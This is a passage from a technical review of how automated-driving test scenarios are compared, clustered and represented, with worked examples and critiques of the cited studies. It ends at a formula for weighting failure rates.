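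How often this happens depends on the data. Lemire generated 100,000 triples of each of three kinds of artificial series. He found no violations for noise or for a standard set of test shapes, but 20% of the triples broke the inequality for random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. An earlier study that he cites found no violations in about 15 million triples of voice recordings. Gaps between cars also change step by step, so they may behave more like random walks than noise, but Lemire did not test traffic data.

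The choice of representative also becomes less stable. Jain (2018) shows in *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* that a copy of a series with some readings repeated is at distance 0 from the original, but at least as far from every other series as the original is. Replacing a representative with such a copy may therefore move some scenarios to another cluster. A representative could lose members just because it was recorded while traffic stood still for a second longer. Jain proposes collapsing repeated readings into one before comparing series.

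The triangle inequality also saves computing time because, as Marteau explains, search programs use it to skip items that must be too far away. Without such shortcuts, comparing every pair of Kerber and colleagues' 46,681 scenarios would take about 1.1 billion comparisons. Dynamic time warping doesn't satisfy the inequality, but Lemire describes a lower bound that is quick to compute and rules out most candidates, so the method's speed is easier to fix than its missing guarantees. Using the largest single difference in the best pairing, instead of the sum, restores the inequality, but this version was usually worse at classifying series.

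### Representations learned by neural networks

A neural network can turn a scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Engineers then compare two scenarios by measuring the straight-line distance between their embeddings. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this distance to find the nearest match for a simulated or recorded scenario. Straight-line distance is a metric, so distances between embeddings satisfy the triangle inequality. But the distance doesn't capture details that the network dropped when it made the embeddings, and what the network keeps depends on how engineers train it.

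Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs*, described 25,000 recorded scenarios from Boston as graphs of vehicles, lanes and their relations. They made two altered copies of each graph by randomly deleting connections and details and adding noise, then trained a network to give both copies nearly the same list of numbers. This kind of training teaches the network to treat small changes as unimportant, but when a vehicle cuts in so close that the car behind can barely brake in time, a small change can determine whether they collide.

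To see what the lists contained, Mütsch and colleagues trained a second network to predict the dataset's labels, such as "starting left turn", from them. It found all the labels for 60% of the scenarios in Boston, but for only 34% in Singapore, which was not in the training data. When they set the clustering algorithm to produce 74 clusters, it left 71% of the scenarios unclustered. They think the unclustered scenarios are mostly ordinary driving without distinctive features. Many clusters matched a recognisable manoeuvre, but others had no obvious common feature.

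A simple test for any similarity measure is to add an irrelevant vehicle to a scenario and check whether the scenario is still grouped the same way. Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, trained a network to compress lane changes from the highD dataset into 64 clusters. They then inserted a distant car that stayed in its lane and had no influence on the ego vehicle into 50 scenarios. Only 6.8% of the scenarios stayed in the same cluster. The share rose to 56.8% when the network also had to learn how the ego vehicle's behaviour changed and how strongly each neighbour affected it.

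This is a large improvement, but the extra training taught the network to discount uninfluential cars, which is what the test measured. More than 40% of the scenarios still moved. Kerber and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness, because an extra car within range changes the number of vehicles, so they never compare the new scenario with the original.

Two camera images that look alike may call for different actions, so *PersonaDrive* (2026), which retrieves examples of human driving for a simulator, adds a written description to each image. *TraVEL* (2026), a system for searching driving videos, uses the ego vehicle's recorded path during training so it can distinguish clips that look alike but show different movements.

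Engineers can also train a network to reproduce a distance designed by hand. *VLMDriver-RAG* (2026) trains its embeddings so that the distances between them match the time-warped graph distance from *VistaScenario*, which makes searching a large collection much easier. The match can't be exact where the original distance violates the triangle inequality, and the network also learns any flaws in the original.

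Scenarios that a good representation groups together may still end differently. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) reports that sorting motorway scenarios into more learned categories made the scenarios within each category more alike, but did not make their outcomes more consistent. The paper suggests that its consistency measure may be too imprecise to show an improvement. If the result is right, though, finer clusters alone do not make a passed test more informative about the rest of its cluster.

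Li, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* that a fixed similarity measure may suit one vehicle and not another. They replace it with a network trained on the crashes of four surrogate models, which stand in for the system under test and take little compute to run. For each untested cut-in, the network learns which tested cut-ins best predict its result. The borders between the regions it assigned to different tests were close to the lines where the surrogates start to crash.

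With ten tests, the method using the learned measure estimated the crash rates of three other simulated vehicles with average errors of 20% to 31%, compared with 36% to 75% for an earlier method by the same researchers that used a handmade measure. However, the three vehicles were the same type of simple driver model as the surrogates, with different settings, so the comparison does not show how the learned measure would work for a system that fails for other reasons, such as one that brakes in time for every car but does not recognise a trailer.

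## How scenarios are sorted into clusters

Engineers can group recorded scenarios by listing scenario types and using rules to assign each recording to a type, or by running a clustering algorithm and then working out what the members of each cluster have in common.

### Expert lists and clusters found in data

A short list of scenario types written by experts can be used to sort a large dataset. In *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020) applied rules to the highD drone recordings of German motorways. They kept the 67,455 scenarios in which another vehicle forces the ego vehicle to react. They then used that other vehicle's path to assign each scenario to one of nine types from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving. The list is easy to read but coarse, with about 7,500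 scenarios per type on average. At least half of the scenarios involve seven or more vehicles, but only one vehicle determines the type, even though the others may block the ego vehicle's way out.

The best argument for expert lists is that they can include situations nobody has recorded, such as the car ahead losing its trailer. Clustering algorithms can only group situations that appear in the recordings. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, consider experts better suited to finding such rare situations and recorded data better suited to broad coverage.

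Rules can also be more accurate for simple manoeuvres. Roßberg and colleagues marked 119 changes of speed or lane by hand in the recordings of 100 highD vehicles. Their rules found 109 and raised 38 false alarms, while a neural network that sorted short snippets of driving into clusters found 86 and raised 199. Most vehicles on a motorway drive almost steadily, so the network had few changes to learn from.

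Clustering is useful because experts overlook scenarios and cannot tell which ones they have overlooked. Langner, Grolig and colleagues, in *Logical Scenario Derivation by Clustering Dynamic-Length-Segments Extracted from Real-World-Driving-Data*, think any expert list almost certainly misses some corner cases. Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible*, add that the level of detail depends on the expert. One expert may stop at "contains a lane change", while another separates out lane changes to the right in front of another vehicle. Clusters from recorded traffic can be used to check both the completeness of an expert's list and its level of detail, so Hauer and colleagues recommend using expert lists and clustering on the same problem.

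Clustering still depends on human judgment, because people choose the data. Hauer and colleagues point out that an algorithm cannot separate wet roads from dry ones if the recordings contain no information about the weather. The highD section they used is straight and has no ramps, so no cluster made from it can show a car joining from a slip road.

The two methods can be combined. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) sorts crash records into 20 clusters using 14 predefined templates and a numerical summary of each written crash report. The reports help separate crashes that fit the same template but happened in different circumstances.

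### Four algorithms that use distances

Six cut-ins are enough to show how clustering algorithms differ. Suppose each is described only by its gap, and the gaps are 6, 8, 11, 50, 54 and 100 metres.

| Algorithm and setting | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| K-means, two clusters | 6, 8, 11 and 50, 54, 100 |
| K-medoids, two clusters | 6, 8, 11 and 50, 54, 100 |
| Agglomerative, average linkage, two clusters | 6, 8, 11, 50, 54 and 100 alone |
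| Agglomerative, Ward linkage, two clusters | 6, 8, 11 and 50, 54, 100 |
| DBSCAN, radius 5 metres, at least 2 scenarios | 6, 8, 11 and 50, 54, with 100 left out |
| DBSCAN, radius 5 metres, at least 3 scenarios | 6, 8, 11, with the rest left out |

K-means starts from a chosen number of centres, k. It assigns every scenario to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its scenarios, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the centres start at 6 and 100 metres, the first round groups the 50-metre gap with the small gaps. The centres then move to 18.75 and 77 metres, the 50-metre gap joins the large gaps, and the centres settle at 8.3 and 68 metres. These steps reduce the inertia, which is the sum of the squared distances between the scenarios and their centres, but different starting centres can lead to a different result.

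K-means works best when the groups are compact and similar in spread. It also assumes that an average of scenarios is meaningful. One cluster centre has a gap of 68 metres, but none of the six cut-ins has a gap near that. The single gap of 100 metres has pulled the centre away from the other two cut-ins in the cluster.

K-medoids uses actual scenarios as centres. The version that Langner and colleagues chose starts with the scenario that has the smallest total distance to all the others, then adds centres one at a time. Next, it tries replacing each centre with each of the other scenarios and keeps any swap that reduces the total distance. In the example it picks the gaps of 8 and 54 metres, so the outlier has little influence. The algorithm never calculates a mean, so it also works with dynamic time warping, where recordings of different lengths have no obvious average.

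Langner and colleagues used clustering for a cruise control that adapts its speed to curves, slopes and speed limits. They cut 8,432 km of test drives in ten countries into road segments and described each by ten features, such as slope, speed limit and number of braking manoeuvres. One cluster of long motorway segments included a road that was not a motorway, because the digital map still listed it as one and the algorithm had no other data on road type.

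Agglomerative clustering starts with every scenario in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and engineers decide afterwards where to cut it. They also have to choose a linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters. In the example, the common linkages all reach the groups {6, 8, 11}, {50, 54} and {100} metres, but they differ on whether the middle group then joins the small gaps or the 100-metre gap. Average linkage uses the mean distance between members, which is 43.7 metres from the middle group to the small gaps and 48 metres to the largest, so it merges the middle group with the small gaps. Ward linkage makes the merge that raises the inertia least, which joins the middle group to the 100-metre gap.

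DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, requires the tester to set a radius and a minimum count, but not the number of clusters. A scenario is a core if at least the minimum count of scenarios, including itself, lie within the radius. A cluster starts from a core, adds every scenario within the radius, and keeps expanding from each new core it adds. The algorithm labels scenarios outside every cluster as noise.

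DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, but it uses one density threshold for the whole dataset. Ordinary scenarios lie close together in recorded traffic and rare ones lie far apart, so a setting that suits the ordinary ones tends to discard the rare ones, which may be the ones to keep in a safety test. For this reason, Kruber, Wurst and Botsch (2020), in *An Unsupervised Random Forest Clustering Technique for Automatic Traffic Scenario Categorization*, regard scenarios that resemble no others as especially interesting. Hauer and colleagues tried density-based clustering but dropped it because the clusters were poor and hard to interpret. Agglomerative clustering gave them nearly the same results as k-means.

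### Decision trees and codebooks

Kruber, Wurst and Botsch derive the similarity measure from the data, so they don't have to put metres and metres per second on a common scale. They use decision trees, which sort items by yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time, such as whether the speed is above 20 metres per second. The trees learn to tell real scenarios from artificial ones spread evenly over the same ranges. Because the artificial scenarios have no structure, the trees can separate the two only by isolating the regions where real scenarios gather. The similarity of two scenarios is the share of trees in which both fall in the same final region.

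The method assumes that scenarios are packed more densely within clusters than they would be if spread evenly. Kruber, Wurst and Botsch applied it to 22,519 simulated collisions and near-collisions on motorways, at crossings and at roundabouts, each described by ten features. Agglomerative clustering placed similar scenarios next to one another, so clusters appeared as bright squares in an image showing the similarity between every pair of scenarios. The method separated most motorway scenarios from urban ones without using labels. But the image needed about 507 million cells, and the number of cells grows with the square of the number of scenarios.

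A setting that stops the trees from splitting further determines the size of the squares. In one part of the picture, the researchers found two clusters of crossing scenarios and one of roundabout scenarios, all ending in side collisions. They suggest that testers could cover all three with varied tests at a single crossing, so even clearly separated clusters do not determine how many tests are needed.

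A follow-up, *Unsupervised and Supervised Learning with the Random Forest Algorithm* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2020), removed this setting by comparing the whole path that two scenarios take through each tree, instead of only where they end up. The researchers picked 100 clusters by eye from 5,131 simulated motorway scenarios, then checked how many newly simulated scenarios fitted one of them. The share was 34% with their standard threshold for a match and 98% with a quarter of that threshold, so the clusters' apparent coverage depends heavily on the threshold.

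In vector quantisation, a neural network learns a fixed-length list of categories, called a codebook. One part of the network compresses a scenario into a list of numbers, which is replaced with the nearest entry in the codebook. Another part then tries to rebuild the scenario from that entry alone. Training reduces the rebuilding error while pulling the entries and the compressed scenarios towards each other. This resembles k-means, except that the network also learns the space in which it measures distances. Engineers still have to choose the size of the codebook, and so assume that traffic falls into that many distinct patterns.

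A common failure is that the network assigns all the scenarios to a few codebook entries and leaves the rest unused. One earlier network used only 49 of its 60 entries. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* describes a network that moves little-used entries towards nearby scenarios during training. It used all 64 entries of one codebook, all 128 of another and 253 of the 256 in a third. At every size, the rebuilding error was more than ten times as large for new scenarios from the same dataset as for the training scenarios.

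### A clustering of 760 motorway scenarios

Hauer and colleagues wanted scenario types that depend as little as possible on an expert's ideas. They took one highD recording of a two-lane carriageway, with 346 scenarios, and one of a three-lane carriageway, with 414. A scenario was one car's trip through the 420 metres that the drone filmed. For each of eight positions around the ego vehicle, they recorded how far away the neighbouring vehicle was along the road and across it, if there was one within 60 metres. This gave 16 time series per scenario, which they processed in five steps:

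1. Z-normalisation subtracts the mean from each time series and divides the result by the standard deviation.
2. Dynamic time warping measures the distance between every pair of scenarios, separately for each of the 16 series.
3. The distances from one scenario to all the others become its coordinates. In the two-lane recording, this gives 346 × 16 = 5,536 coordinates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
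4. Principal component analysis replaces the coordinates with a small number of combinations that preserve most of the differences between scenarios. Fifteen combinations kept 95% of the variance.
5. K-means sorts the scenarios, once for every number of clusters from two up to the number of scenarios.

Turning distances into coordinates lets k-means cluster recordings of different lengths, which it cannot average directly. But a scenario's position then depends on which other scenarios are in the dataset, and each added recording gives all the others 16 more coordinates.

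The researchers first chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score. For each scenario, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 for a scenario much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative for one closer to another cluster. Among the six cut-ins, the one with a gap of 54 metres scores 0.45 when k-means makes two clusters and 0.91 when it makes three.

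For both recordings, the average score was highest at two clusters. On the two-lane road, the two clusters differed only in which side other cars drove on, which depended on the ego vehicle's lane. Most of the three-lane scenarios split the same way. The highest score was only about a third of the maximum possible, and a wide range of larger cluster counts scored about as well.

Hauer and colleagues then turned to the elbow rule, which picks the point after which extra clusters reduce the inertia only slightly. For the six cut-ins, the inertia is 6,897 with one cluster, 1,557 with two, 21 with three and 10 with four, so the bend is at three. On the motorway data, a bend-finding algorithm gave 57 clusters for the two-lane recording and 78 for the three-lane one, or about six and five scenarios per cluster respectively. The researchers inspected all the clusters and judged that they covered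 38 and 67 distinct types. They attribute the duplicates to some types being so rare that k-means splits the common ones into several clusters before it separates the rare ones.

Z-normalisation discards information that matters for safety testing. Suppose the gap to the car ahead closes from 40 to 30 metres in two seconds, with readings of 40, 35 and 30. The mean is 35 and the standard deviation 4.08, so the normalised readings are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A gap that closes from 12 to 2 metres, with readings of 12, 7 and 2, gets the same values, and so does one that shrinks steadily from 40 to only 39. At the last reading, avoiding contact takes a deceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared when the gap is 30 metres and 6.3 when it is 2 metres.

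Hauer and colleagues chose this normalisation to group scenarios by structure rather than by absolute values. This is reasonable if testers later vary the distances within each scenario type, but dangerous if they run one recorded scenario from a cluster and treat the whole cluster as tested.

### Whether there is a natural number of clusters

Researchers have sorted scenarios from the same motorway dataset into very different numbers of groups:

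| Source | Groups | What determined the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ponn and colleagues | 9 | Expert list |
| Hauer and colleagues | 2 in each recording | Silhouette score |
| Hauer and colleagues | 57 and 78 | Elbow rule |
| Hauer and colleagues | 38 and 67 | Inspection of the elbow clusters |
| *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* | 64, 128 and 253 | Chosen codebook size |

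These studies divide the recordings differently, so their cluster counts need not agree. But Hauer and colleagues got both 2 and 57 clusters from the same scenarios and distances by changing only the rule. Other studies set their own limits. Langner and colleagues found an elbow at 24 clusters but tried no more than 30. Kruber, Wurst and colleagues say the right number depends on the problem.

A dataset has a natural number of clusters if there are wide empty spaces between its groups. The six cut-ins have two such spaces, one between the gaps of 11 and 50 metres and one between those of 54 and 100 metres. Distances and speeds in traffic vary continuously, and the flat silhouette scores suggest that the motorway data has few such spaces. Hauer and colleagues describe choosing the number of clusters as choosing how different two scenarios can be and still count as the same. That limit depends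 on the purpose of the test and cannot be determined from the recordings. Using more clusters makes the scenarios in each one more alike, but it requires more tests and more recorded data to fill every cluster.

### How researchers check clusters

Weber and colleagues warn that a clustering algorithm always divides the data, whether or not the data has any structure. They therefore compared their clusters with labels assigned by a set of rules. A drone had recorded 369 close encounters between two vehicles at a junction in Aachen, and the rules sorted these into ten types. The comparison used purity, the share of all scenarios that have the most common label in their cluster. Putting every scenario into one cluster gives a purity of 35%, because 130 of them show one vehicle following another.

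Agglomerative clustering did better than k-means at every number of clusters, and DBSCAN did much worse than both. The agglomerative result rose by about 20% between four and five clusters and levelled off at 41 clusters, with a purity of 84%. Purity varied widely between clusters. With 20 clusters, 48 of the 49 members of one cluster had the same label, while in another, with 26 members, the most common label covered only 35%.

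Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and 369 clusters of one scenario each would score 100%. It also measures only agreement with the rules, which Weber and colleagues do not regard as ground truth. If clustering is meant to find scenario types that experts missed, a perfect match with expert labels would mean it had found none.

Most studies also rely on people inspecting the clusters. Weber and colleagues drew the vehicles' paths over an aerial photograph of the junction, which makes it easy to spot a turn in the wrong cluster. The picture shows where the vehicles went but not how close in time they came to each other, so a near miss can look identical to a safe crossing.

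Researchers can also check whether clusters are stable by clustering many random subsets of the recordings and counting how often two scenarios that share a cluster in one run also share one in the next. Roßberg and colleagues ran a similar test by adding an irrelevant car to scenarios and measuring how many stayed in their cluster. With the same network, after its extra training, the share was 57% for the learned codebook, 25% for agglomerative clustering and 18% for k-means, although the clusters were about equally pure. Clusters can be stable but too coarse to be useful. Hauer and colleagues' division by lane, for example, would probably reappear in almost any subset of their data.

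A cluster can pass all of these checks even if its members produce different test results, because none of the checks involves running the system under test. For example, two scenarios might differ only in the gap to the car ahead, which closes from 40 to 30 metres in one and from 12 to 2 in the other. After z-normalisation, the distance between them is 0, so the difference in gap doesn't lower the silhouette score. Both would be labelled "approaching the car ahead", their normalised curves look identical, and clustering any subset that contains both would put them in the same cluster. But if the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the system takes three seconds to recognise the car ahead, a system that starts 40 metres away still has 25 metres in which to brake gently, while one that starts 12 metres away hits the car after 2.4 seconds.

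## Choosing the scenario that stands for a cluster

If scenarios in the same cluster can end differently, the choice of which one to run affects what testers learn about the cluster. They can choose the most central scenario as the representative, an extreme one, one at the border between passing and failing, or the worst one. They can also choose a small subset that approximates the whole cluster.

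Suppose a cluster contains seven cut-ins with gaps of 12, 16, 20, 28, 30, 34 and 40 metres, all with a closing speed of 5 metres per second. The system takes three seconds to recognise the other car, then brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 15 metres before braking starts and by another 1.6 metres during braking, so the system fails at 12 and 16 metres and passes at the other five gaps.

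| Choice | Gaps tested | Results | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most central member (medoid) | 28 m | Pass | Checking typical behaviour |
| Extreme members (archetypes) | 12 m and 40 m | Fail, pass | Showing the variety within the cluster |
| Members at the border | 16 m and 20 m | Fail, pass | Locating where failures begin |
| Worst member | 12 m | Fail | Finding out whether the system fails at all |
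| Subset of two (coreset) | 16 m and 34 m | Fail, pass | Approximating the whole cluster |

A tester who ran only the medoid would conclude that the system handles all seven cut-ins. The tester can pick the medoid, the extremes and the coreset before running any scenarios because they depend only on the distances between scenarios, but the border and the worst member depend on how the system behaves. The worst member is easy to guess here, where only the gap varies, but not when ten parameters vary.

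### Medoids from crash databases

The medoid is the cluster member with the smallest total distance to the others. Watanabe, Malý and colleagues, in *Methodology of Scenario Clustering for Predictive Safety Functions*, use a variant that limits the influence of outliers. They divide each member's distance to the candidate by that member's total distance to the cluster, add up the results, and choose the candidate with the lowest sum. They applied this method to 973 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. The near-crashes are useful because an emergency braking system must also be tested for unnecessary braking.

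They also score how well a representative matches its cluster. For each feature, they calculate the share of members with the same value as the representative, then average these shares. If eight of ten members share its manoeuvre and six share the event that created the danger, the score is 0.7. The score leaves out speed because two recorded speeds are rarely identical. Speed largely determines whether a car can stop in time, yet a representative can score well even if most members travel much faster.

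In a crash database, a cluster's medoid represents a typical crash, which differs greatly from typical driving. Perveen, Bastien and colleagues (2024), in *Deploying a machine learning algorithm (k-medoids) to reduce the multidimensional parameter space*, used k-medoids to reduce the British STATS19 accident data to a diverse set of scenarios likely to cause injury. They report that the method also revealed previously unknown injury scenarios in adverse environmental conditions. Such a set is useful for finding failures, but because human drivers caused most of these crashes, it may miss situations that people handle easily and an automated vehicle does not.

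### Testing medoids against real crashes

Few studies check whether a medoid predicts the results of the rest of its cluster. Sander and Lubbe (2018), in *The potential of clustering methods to define intersection test scenarios*, checked this for automated emergency braking. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, had announced that it would add intersection tests from 2020 but had not said which ones, so they asked whether the tests could be drawn from a few clusters.

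One study used German crashes from 1999 to 2016, including 784 between cars on straight crossing paths and 453 in which a car turned left across the path of an oncoming one. It identified the variables that accounted for most of the differences between crashes, then clustered each crash type separately using agglomerative clustering, k-medoids and latent class clustering. The last method assumes that each cluster has its own probability distribution and estimates these distributions from the data. The study used the medoid of each cluster as a test scenario, weighted by how common the cluster was in real crashes. It then simulated the crashes again with an emergency braking system that intervened once neither driver could reasonably avoid a collision by braking or steering.

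Sander and Lubbe found that every set of clustering variables produced clusters that mixed crashes the system avoided with crashes it did not. The medoids did not predict the most common result in their clusters. The number of clusters changed substantially with the choice of variables, and the average silhouette score never reached 0.7, the usual threshold for a strong structure. They concluded that they could not reduce the crashes to a set of test scenarios and still predict how the system would perform on the road. They recommend simulating many crashes and using a limited number of physical tests to check the simulation.

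A medoid could mislead even if it did predict the most common result in its cluster. *Predicting Safety Benefits of Automated Emergency Braking at Intersections* (Sander, 2018) estimated, in a related study of straight crossing crashes, that an idealised system would avoid about 80% of them. If every cluster had this mix and every medoid behaved like the majority, the system would pass every test, and the tester would miss the roughly one in five crashes it fails to avoid.

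Sander later judged that "avoided" and "not avoided" were too crude as outcomes, because two nearly identical runs can get opposite labels when one car stops with 10 centimetres to spare and the other makes contact at walking pace. He therefore added impact severity and injury risk to his next simulations. This could make clusters look more uniform, but it does not help a tester whose criterion is "no collision".

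The negative result also applies only to the methods Sander tried. He did not test neural networks, for example, and his search for the main variables could detect only linear relationships. He notes that other researchers had found thirteen clusters of crashes at T-junctions and six at crossroads, but they had accepted an average silhouette score of 0.38 as strong enough, whereas he considers any structure below 0.5 weak and possibly artificial. They had also clustered all types of junction crash together, and these differ more from one another than crashes of a single type do. Using fewer variables, or giving categories priority over measurements, produced clearer clusters in Sander's data too, but discarded information that affects the outcome.

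### Extreme members

Archetypes are the extreme members of a cluster. Schütt and colleagues used them to reduce the roughly 400 simulations of their first experiment, in which the ego vehicle turns right and a pedestrian is hidden from view. They used dynamic time warping to compare every pair of runs separately by the ego vehicle's path, its distance from the pedestrian along the road, and the worst time to collision, which assumes that the vehicle and the pedestrian both move in the most dangerous way possible. They then projected the runs into a low-dimensional space, where similar runs lie close together, and clustered them there with DBSCAN.

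Schütt and colleagues then drew a hull around each cluster, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its members. The archetypes are at the corners of the hull. Each of the two clusters had 15 archetypes, and adding one typical run from the centre of each cluster gave 32 scenarios. This is 8% of 400, which they round to a tenth.

When runs were clustered by the ego vehicle's path, the most critical ones lay along the border between clusters. The ego vehicle passes after the pedestrian on one side of this border and before the pedestrian on the other, and near the border they collide or nearly do. The medoids of such clusters would be fairly harmless runs, while choosing runs on the hull would be more likely to include the dangerous ones. Clustering by worst time to collision instead separated high, medium and low criticality, so the choice of distance measure determines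 whether the dangerous runs form their own cluster or lie along a border.

Archetypes are extreme scenarios, and every other member of the cluster is treated as a mixture of them. This works for a scenario's description but not necessarily for its outcome. If the car passes well before the pedestrian in one run and well after in another, both runs are safe, but the car may hit the pedestrian in the run halfway between them. Testing only the archetypes can therefore miss a collision that lies between them.

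Schütt and colleagues had to make all 400 runs before they could draw these clusters, so selecting 32 does not shorten the first round of testing. It does reduce later work if the tester repeats only the selected runs on a test track or in a slower, more realistic simulator. Schütt and colleagues left for future work the measurement of how much of the logical scenario the 32 runs cover and how likely they are to miss an unknown critical case.

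The method did not work in Schütt and colleagues' second experiment, which had about 300 runs in which another car crossed the ego vehicle's path. The critical runs formed a cluster with dents, so they did not draw a hull and obtained no reduced set. Crashes formed a separate cluster partly because this simulator stopped at every collision, which cut the ego vehicle's path short. In the first simulator, vehicles passed through each other and continued. Comparing the 300 runs took about three hours, and they estimate that a grid of 3,375 runs would take 15 days.

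### The border and the worst case

Two neighbouring scenarios, one passed and one failed, show where the system's limit lies. In the cluster of seven cut-ins, the tester can find them in three runs. The system passes at the middle gap of 28 metres, fails at 16 and passes at 20. If a larger gap never makes the outcome worse, the tester then knows all seven results. When scenarios differ in more than one parameter, the limit for one depends on the others, and the tester needs many more runs to find it. For a system that immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the limit is a gap of 6.3 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and 14.1 metres at 15 metres per second.

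"Boundary test" can also mean a test at the edge of a parameter range. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides each continuous parameter into bins and requires tests at both ends of every bin where feasible. Engineers can choose these tests in advance, but, as with a grid, the system's limit may lie between two of them.

The worst scenario in a cluster supports the strongest conclusion from a single run, because a system that passes it will pass the whole cluster. But the tester has to know that it is the worst, and it must be possible to pass. If a vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, no system can avoid a collision by braking alone, so the tester learns nothing about a particular system when it fails. *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) therefore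 defines a good test as one in which a correct system comes close to the limits of safe behaviour and a faulty one exceeds them.

Testers can also rank scenarios by difficulty without running the system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades cut-ins by how the deceleration they require compares with that of recorded cut-ins, and counts those between the 1st and 10th percentiles as medium risk. Each test runs three times to allow for chance, and a vehicle that fails in any scenario fails the whole assessment. This ranking treats every vehicle alike, but it measures only how hard the braking is, so a mild cut-in by a vehicle that the system does not recognise would rank as easy.

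### Coresets

In machine learning, a coreset is a small subset of a dataset chosen so that a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on all the data. *ScenicRules* applies this idea to its common scenarios. With up to three other road users, its generator can produce over a million combinations of road users, manoeuvres and positions. *ScenicRules* represents each scenario as a list of codes, with one for the ego vehicle's manoeuvre followed by two for each other road user, giving its position and manoeuvre. The distance between two scenarios is the number of codes that differ, after matching the other road users to minimise this number.

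A greedy algorithm then repeatedly adds the scenario that is farthest from those already chosen. For two other vehicles and a pedestrian, it chose 100 of 3,232 possible scenarios. Every remaining scenario differs from its nearest chosen one in at most two of seven codes, and the chosen set includes every combination of manoeuvre and position.

A difference of only two codes can still turn a car driving straight ahead of the ego vehicle into one that turns left across its path. The benchmark measures how close the scenarios' descriptions are, but the equivalent of the machine-learning test would be to check that a driving system fails about as often on the 100 chosen scenarios as on all 3,232. Each chosen scenario is also a small program with ranges of speeds and distances, so the tester still has to search it for concrete runs. The algorithm aims for even coverage and doesn't favour dangerous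 situations, so the benchmark adds 27 near-accident scenarios separately.

### Representatives for one version of the software

A scenario chosen to represent a cluster can stop doing so when the software changes, for example if a more cautious version never makes the lane change. Hauer and colleagues showed that this also happens when every version changes lanes. They tested three versions of a motorway system moving in behind a slower car. Version A planned to keep a time gap of 0.5 seconds, and version B planned to keep 1.2 seconds. Version C was the same as B but adjusted its speed more slowly, as a developer might choose for comfort.

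Hauer and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far, to search a logical scenario with five parameters for each version's most dangerous lane change. They then ran each version in all three scenarios found. The table gives the smallest margin in metres beyond the required safe distance, and a negative number means the car came too close.

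| Scenario found for | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Version B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Version C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Version A came 14 metres too close in its own worst scenario but passed the other two, one of them with 20 metres to spare. A tester who had kept only those two would have approved it. Old tests can still be useful, since version C failed all three scenarios, but the tester could not have known this in advance. Version B passed all three, but its margin appeared twice as large in A's worst scenario as in its own.

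The same objection applies to recorded drives, because a situation that was critical for the recording car may be easy for another. In 2021, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt concluded that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to purely random testing. Hauer and colleagues recommend that testers keep the logical scenarios and search for new concrete ones for every version. They accept reuse if an engineer can show that the tests are still good, for instance because the driving behaviour has not changed.

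Repeating the search for each version takes many simulations. Each search took 400 for one simple lane change. At that rate, a catalogue of 100 logical scenarios would need 40,000 simulations per version, or about 28 days on one computer at a minute each. A hundred computers could finish in about seven hours, so this is feasible in simulation but not on a test track. A search can also miss the worst case, which is why Hauer and colleagues call version B only "seemingly" safe. If every version faces different tests, their pass rates are not directly comparable.

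After fixing a failure, developers need to check that it has gone. Rerunning the original scenario may not be enough, because the car may now arrive half a second later and miss the conflict by luck. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a family of variants around each failure. A language model proposes changes to the weather, the route or the other road users that should preserve the cause. Fixed rules turn these into runnable scenarios, and simulation and manual review check whether the cause is still the same. The share of variants that reproduced the cause was 6.7 percentage points higher than with a language model working without this guidance, a difference that could be chance. When borderline cases counted too, the difference was 10.6 points and statistically significant. Because the variants all derive from the way the old version failed, they are poorly suited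 to finding new faults.

Li and colleagues try to avoid a new search for each vehicle by choosing one fixed set of scenarios that works for many. They select 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins that minimize the largest error in the estimated crash rate across several surrogate models, which range from aggressive to conservative drivers. They prove that this limit on the error also holds for any vehicle whose crash probability is a weighted average of the surrogates' probabilities, with the same weights in every scenario. The limit isn't guaranteed for other vehicles, and the tester would need many more than 20 runs to find out whether a new vehicle meets this condition.

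## Sampling scenarios and weighting the results

A system's failure rate in traffic depends on how likely it is to fail in each scenario and how often that scenario occurs. To estimate this rate, a tester therefore has to weight each test result by how much traffic it represents.

### The failure rate as a sum

Let p(x) be the exposure of scenario x, expressed as its share of real traffic, and let P(F | x) be the probability that the system fails in it. The failure rate μ is a sum over all scenarios:

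μ = Σ P(F | x) p(x)

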